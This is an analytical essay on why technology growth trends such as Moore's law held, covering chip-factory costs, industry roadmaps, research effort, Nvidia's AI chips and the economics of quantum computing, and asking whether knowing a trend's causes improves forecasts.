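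Rock's law has been a poor forecast in recent years. A leading factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, and doubling every four years would have raised the cost past $90 billion by 2026. In 2025 TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories and some other buildings, or less than $28 billion per factory. The comparison is rough because factories vary so much in size, but costs seem to have doubled in about ten years instead of four.

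The cycle never paid for everything, and governments covered some of the cost. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government spent a quarter of a billion dollars on a joint research programme with five electronics companies, covering 40 per cent of its cost. The United States passed a large subsidy for chipmaking, the CHIPS and Science Act, in 2022.

### From forecast to schedule

Moore's law is a standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies plan around a forecast and so make it come true. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed the law to steer research, sell chips and beat competitors. But Moore told Mollick that when he revised the forecast in 1975, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it".

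Mollick thinks Japanese competition did more to enforce the pace in the years that followed. Memory chips became cheaper to make as production grew, so the first company to reach the market could undercut later entrants. American companies tried to build features of the following generation into their 64-kilobit memory chips and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their previous design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of world memory sales. Such a delay would have postponed the whole generation before Japanese competitors entered the market, but now a company lost business if it fell behind the usual pace or tried to get ahead and failed.

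A formal schedule came later. A new generation of chips needs new optics, materials and factory equipment, all ready at the same time. Intel could not develop all of these itself, and Moore's closest associates helped set up national and then international roadmaps, which listed for suppliers what the industry would need and when. SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored the first roadmap in the early 1990s to speed up progress. In the mid-1990s the time between generations fell from three years to two, and Flamm gives the roadmap much of the credit.

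His chronology suggests a further cause. In 1991 Intel was three years behind the memory makers in adopting new processes, and moved to a two-year cycle to catch up. That could explain Intel's pace until 1997, when it caught up, but not why it kept the two-year cycle until 2014. The last international roadmap, which was incomplete, appeared in 2012, shortly before the two-year cycle ended. The timing fits the idea that the roadmap had kept the industry on schedule, though companies may equally have abandoned the roadmap because they could no longer meet its targets.

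### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate while the research effort behind it rose steeply. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The research effort therefore doubled about every 11 years. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now need 36 years for a doubling that once took two.

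Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is an odd standard for judging research. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The first doubling added only the original density, while the next would add about 32 million times that amount. Measured by the absolute gain in density, researchers have become far more productive.

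The objection to the word "harder" is fair, but it makes little difference to a forecaster. Either way, each doubling takes more people than the last, so anyone who forecasts by extending Moore's law also assumes that somebody will keep paying for a growing workforce.

### AI chips

The sales mechanism is unusually strong for AI chips. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $20 billion from its new Rubin generation. The quarter's revenue would pay for four factories at TSMC's Arizona prices. Nvidia doesn't build factories, but its orders help TSMC build them. The cycle will last only if Nvidia's customers eventually earn enough from AI to keep buying, whereas sales of personal computers depended on millions of separate households.

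Research effort has grown much faster for Huang's law than it did for Moore's law. According to Nvidia's annual reports, its research and development spending rose from $1.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2013 to $7.3 billion ten years later. Spending doubled every 3.7 years on average, over almost the same period as the thousandfold gain in Dally's series. Some of the increase was inflation, and some went to products other than AI chips. Even so, part of the speed of Huang's law probably comes from spending growth that no company can keep up for several decades. AI systems that do engineering work could ease this limit by letting Nvidia expand its research without hiring in proportion.

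AI chips differ most from Moore's law in lacking a single component that engineers can keep improving. Engineers could keep shrinking the transistor for decades, but Dally's breakdown shows that Nvidia's largest gains came from shorter number formats and tensor cores, which leave little room for further improvement. Engineers may well find a new source of improvement each time they need one, but the size of the last gain is little help in predicting the next.

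Nvidia also largely sets the pace for AI chips. Its plans can coordinate its suppliers much as the industry roadmap did, perhaps more easily, since nobody has to negotiate them. But in the 1980s memory market, several strong competitors were ready to profit from any delay. Google and AMD put some of the same pressure on Nvidia. If they fall too far behind, a late Nvidia generation could delay the whole trend, as late American memory chips would have done before Japanese firms entered the market.

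### Quantum computers

Quantum computing has no single component for everyone to improve. Companies are building qubits from superconducting circuits, ions, neutral atoms, photons and electrons in silicon. Martonosi and Roetteler reported from a 2018 workshop that the winner was "far from clear", and it remains so in late 2026.

A growth law can hold even when technologies compete. Mollick counts at least 11 competing families of logic circuit in the chip industry of the 1970s, most of which proved unusable beyond a certain complexity. The number of components on a chip still grew quickly. But those circuits were all printed on silicon, so better printing helped every family. In quantum computing, by contrast, a better laser for trapping atoms doesn't improve a superconducting chip.

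Shrinking also helps qubits much less than it helped transistors. Ezratty explains that a superconducting qubit takes up a square several millimetres wide, mainly because of its capacitors and the resonator that reads it. The resonator is about 1.25 centimetres long, a length that depends on the microwave wavelength, and is folded to save space. At three millimetres a side, a million qubits would cover nine square metres, more than the area of 100 of the largest wafers now in use. Smaller qubits can also perform worse, and one of the biggest gains in coherence came from enlarging them.

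Silicon spin qubits, which store information in single electrons, are the main exception. They are about 100 nanometres across, so millions could fit on a chip, and manufacturers can make them with ordinary chipmaking equipment. However, Ezratty reports that a full production cycle can take more than a year and a half, compared with about a month for a superconducting chip. Engineers therefore wait much longer to learn from each attempt.

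Ezratty thinks something like Moore's law is more likely in the electronics that control the qubits. These can use up to 100 watts per qubit, or 100 megawatts for a machine with a million qubits, and he thinks this should fall to a few thousandths of a watt per qubit. But companies will invest heavily in such electronics only if they expect to sell many quantum computers, and they can't sell many until the electronics become cheaper.

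The 2018 workshop saw "no positive prognosis" for a virtuous cycle in quantum computing. Starting one would take a wider range of useful applications that could run on small machines. Progress might stall if no useful application appeared in the first ten years. A committee of the US National Academies also warned, in its 2019 report on quantum computing, that research could decline sharply without government money if early machines did not sell.

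Sales have grown since then but remain tiny. IonQ had revenue of about $40 million in the third quarter of 2025, part of it from satellite and networking businesses it had bought. Nvidia's revenue in the comparable quarter was about 1,400 times IonQ's. Some customers are public bodies or charities. For example, Denmark's state investment fund and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are paying for the neutral-atom computer Magne.

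Investors and governments pay for most of the progress instead. Ezratty counted at least $15 billion from governments and about $7 billion in venture capital by 2023. In autumn 2025, PsiQuantum, which is developing photonic machines, raised $1 billion, and IonQ raised $2 billion, more than 12 years of its sales at that quarter's rate. In November 2025, the US Department of Energy committed $625 million over five years to its quantum research centres.

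This money buys more than it would in ordinary chipmaking, because a factory for superconducting qubits costs less than $50 million, according to Ezratty, less than half a per cent of the price of an advanced chip factory. Universities can afford one, so the field does not yet need huge sales to survive. Machines with a million qubits will cost far more, and he expects the economics to be closer to those of supercomputers, which sell in small numbers, than to those of personal computers.

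Quantum computing companies have their own roadmaps rather than a shared one. These can work as targets, and IBM met its published qubit counts until it shifted its aim to better qubits. But they don't coordinate suppliers, because the companies need different equipment at different times. DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the nearest thing to a common standard, a programme assessing whether any company can build, by 2033, a quantum computer worth more than it costs to run. Eleven companies with several kinds of qubit reached its second stage in November 2025. DARPA judges each company's plan but doesn't combine them into a shared roadmap.

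### Whether a known cause makes a law more reliable

A forecaster who understood why Moore's law held would have had some advantage over one who only fitted a trend to past costs. Flamm's identity shows that falling costs depended on larger wafers as well as narrower circuit lines. Intel's introduction of its 22 nm process without larger wafers was therefore a warning about future costs that the forecaster could not have got from the trend alone.

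The same knowledge would have led forecasters to predict, wrongly, that transistor counts would fall below the trend. By 2014 the roadmap and the two-year cycle had both ended, but ten years later Nvidia's B200 was almost exactly on the old trend line because Nvidia had put two dies in one package. The causes explained progress in manufacturing well, but chip companies could keep raising the transistor count in other ways.

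The causes were also not enough to sustain every trend in the industry. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising around 2004, even though transistors were still shrinking, sales and research were growing, and the industry was following its roadmap. Some technologies have also improved rapidly without these causes. The coherence times of superconducting qubits improved almost 100,000-fold between 1999 and 2012, when hardly anyone was selling quantum computers.

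Causes are also easy to find once a trend has succeeded. Mollick points out that Moore's law is unsurprisingly accurate, since people attached the label to the trends "after the fact". The explanations also change with the period, from cheap components in the 1960s to Japanese competition around 1980 and roadmaps in the 1990s. In 2013, just before D-Wave's qubit growth slowed, an admirer of Rose's law could have made a similar case for the company, which had one type of qubit, paying customers, willing investors and a chief executive committed to the target.

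Even a correct explanation of a trend may not predict its rate. Chipmakers were shrinking the same component and selling to the same growing market both when generations lasted three years and when they lasted two. A forecaster would still have needed past data to estimate the doubling time, and Farmer and Lafond's tests show that such estimates are useful even when nobody has explained the trend.

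A proposed cause is more convincing if someone predicts in advance what should happen without it. The 2018 workshop did roughly this when it warned that progress might stall without a useful application within ten years. Eight years later, progress has not stalled, and Quantinuum's quantum volume has grown faster than its earlier trend. So far, money from investors and governments has made up for the lack of revenue from customers, though these funders have not yet had to pay for a million-qubit machine.
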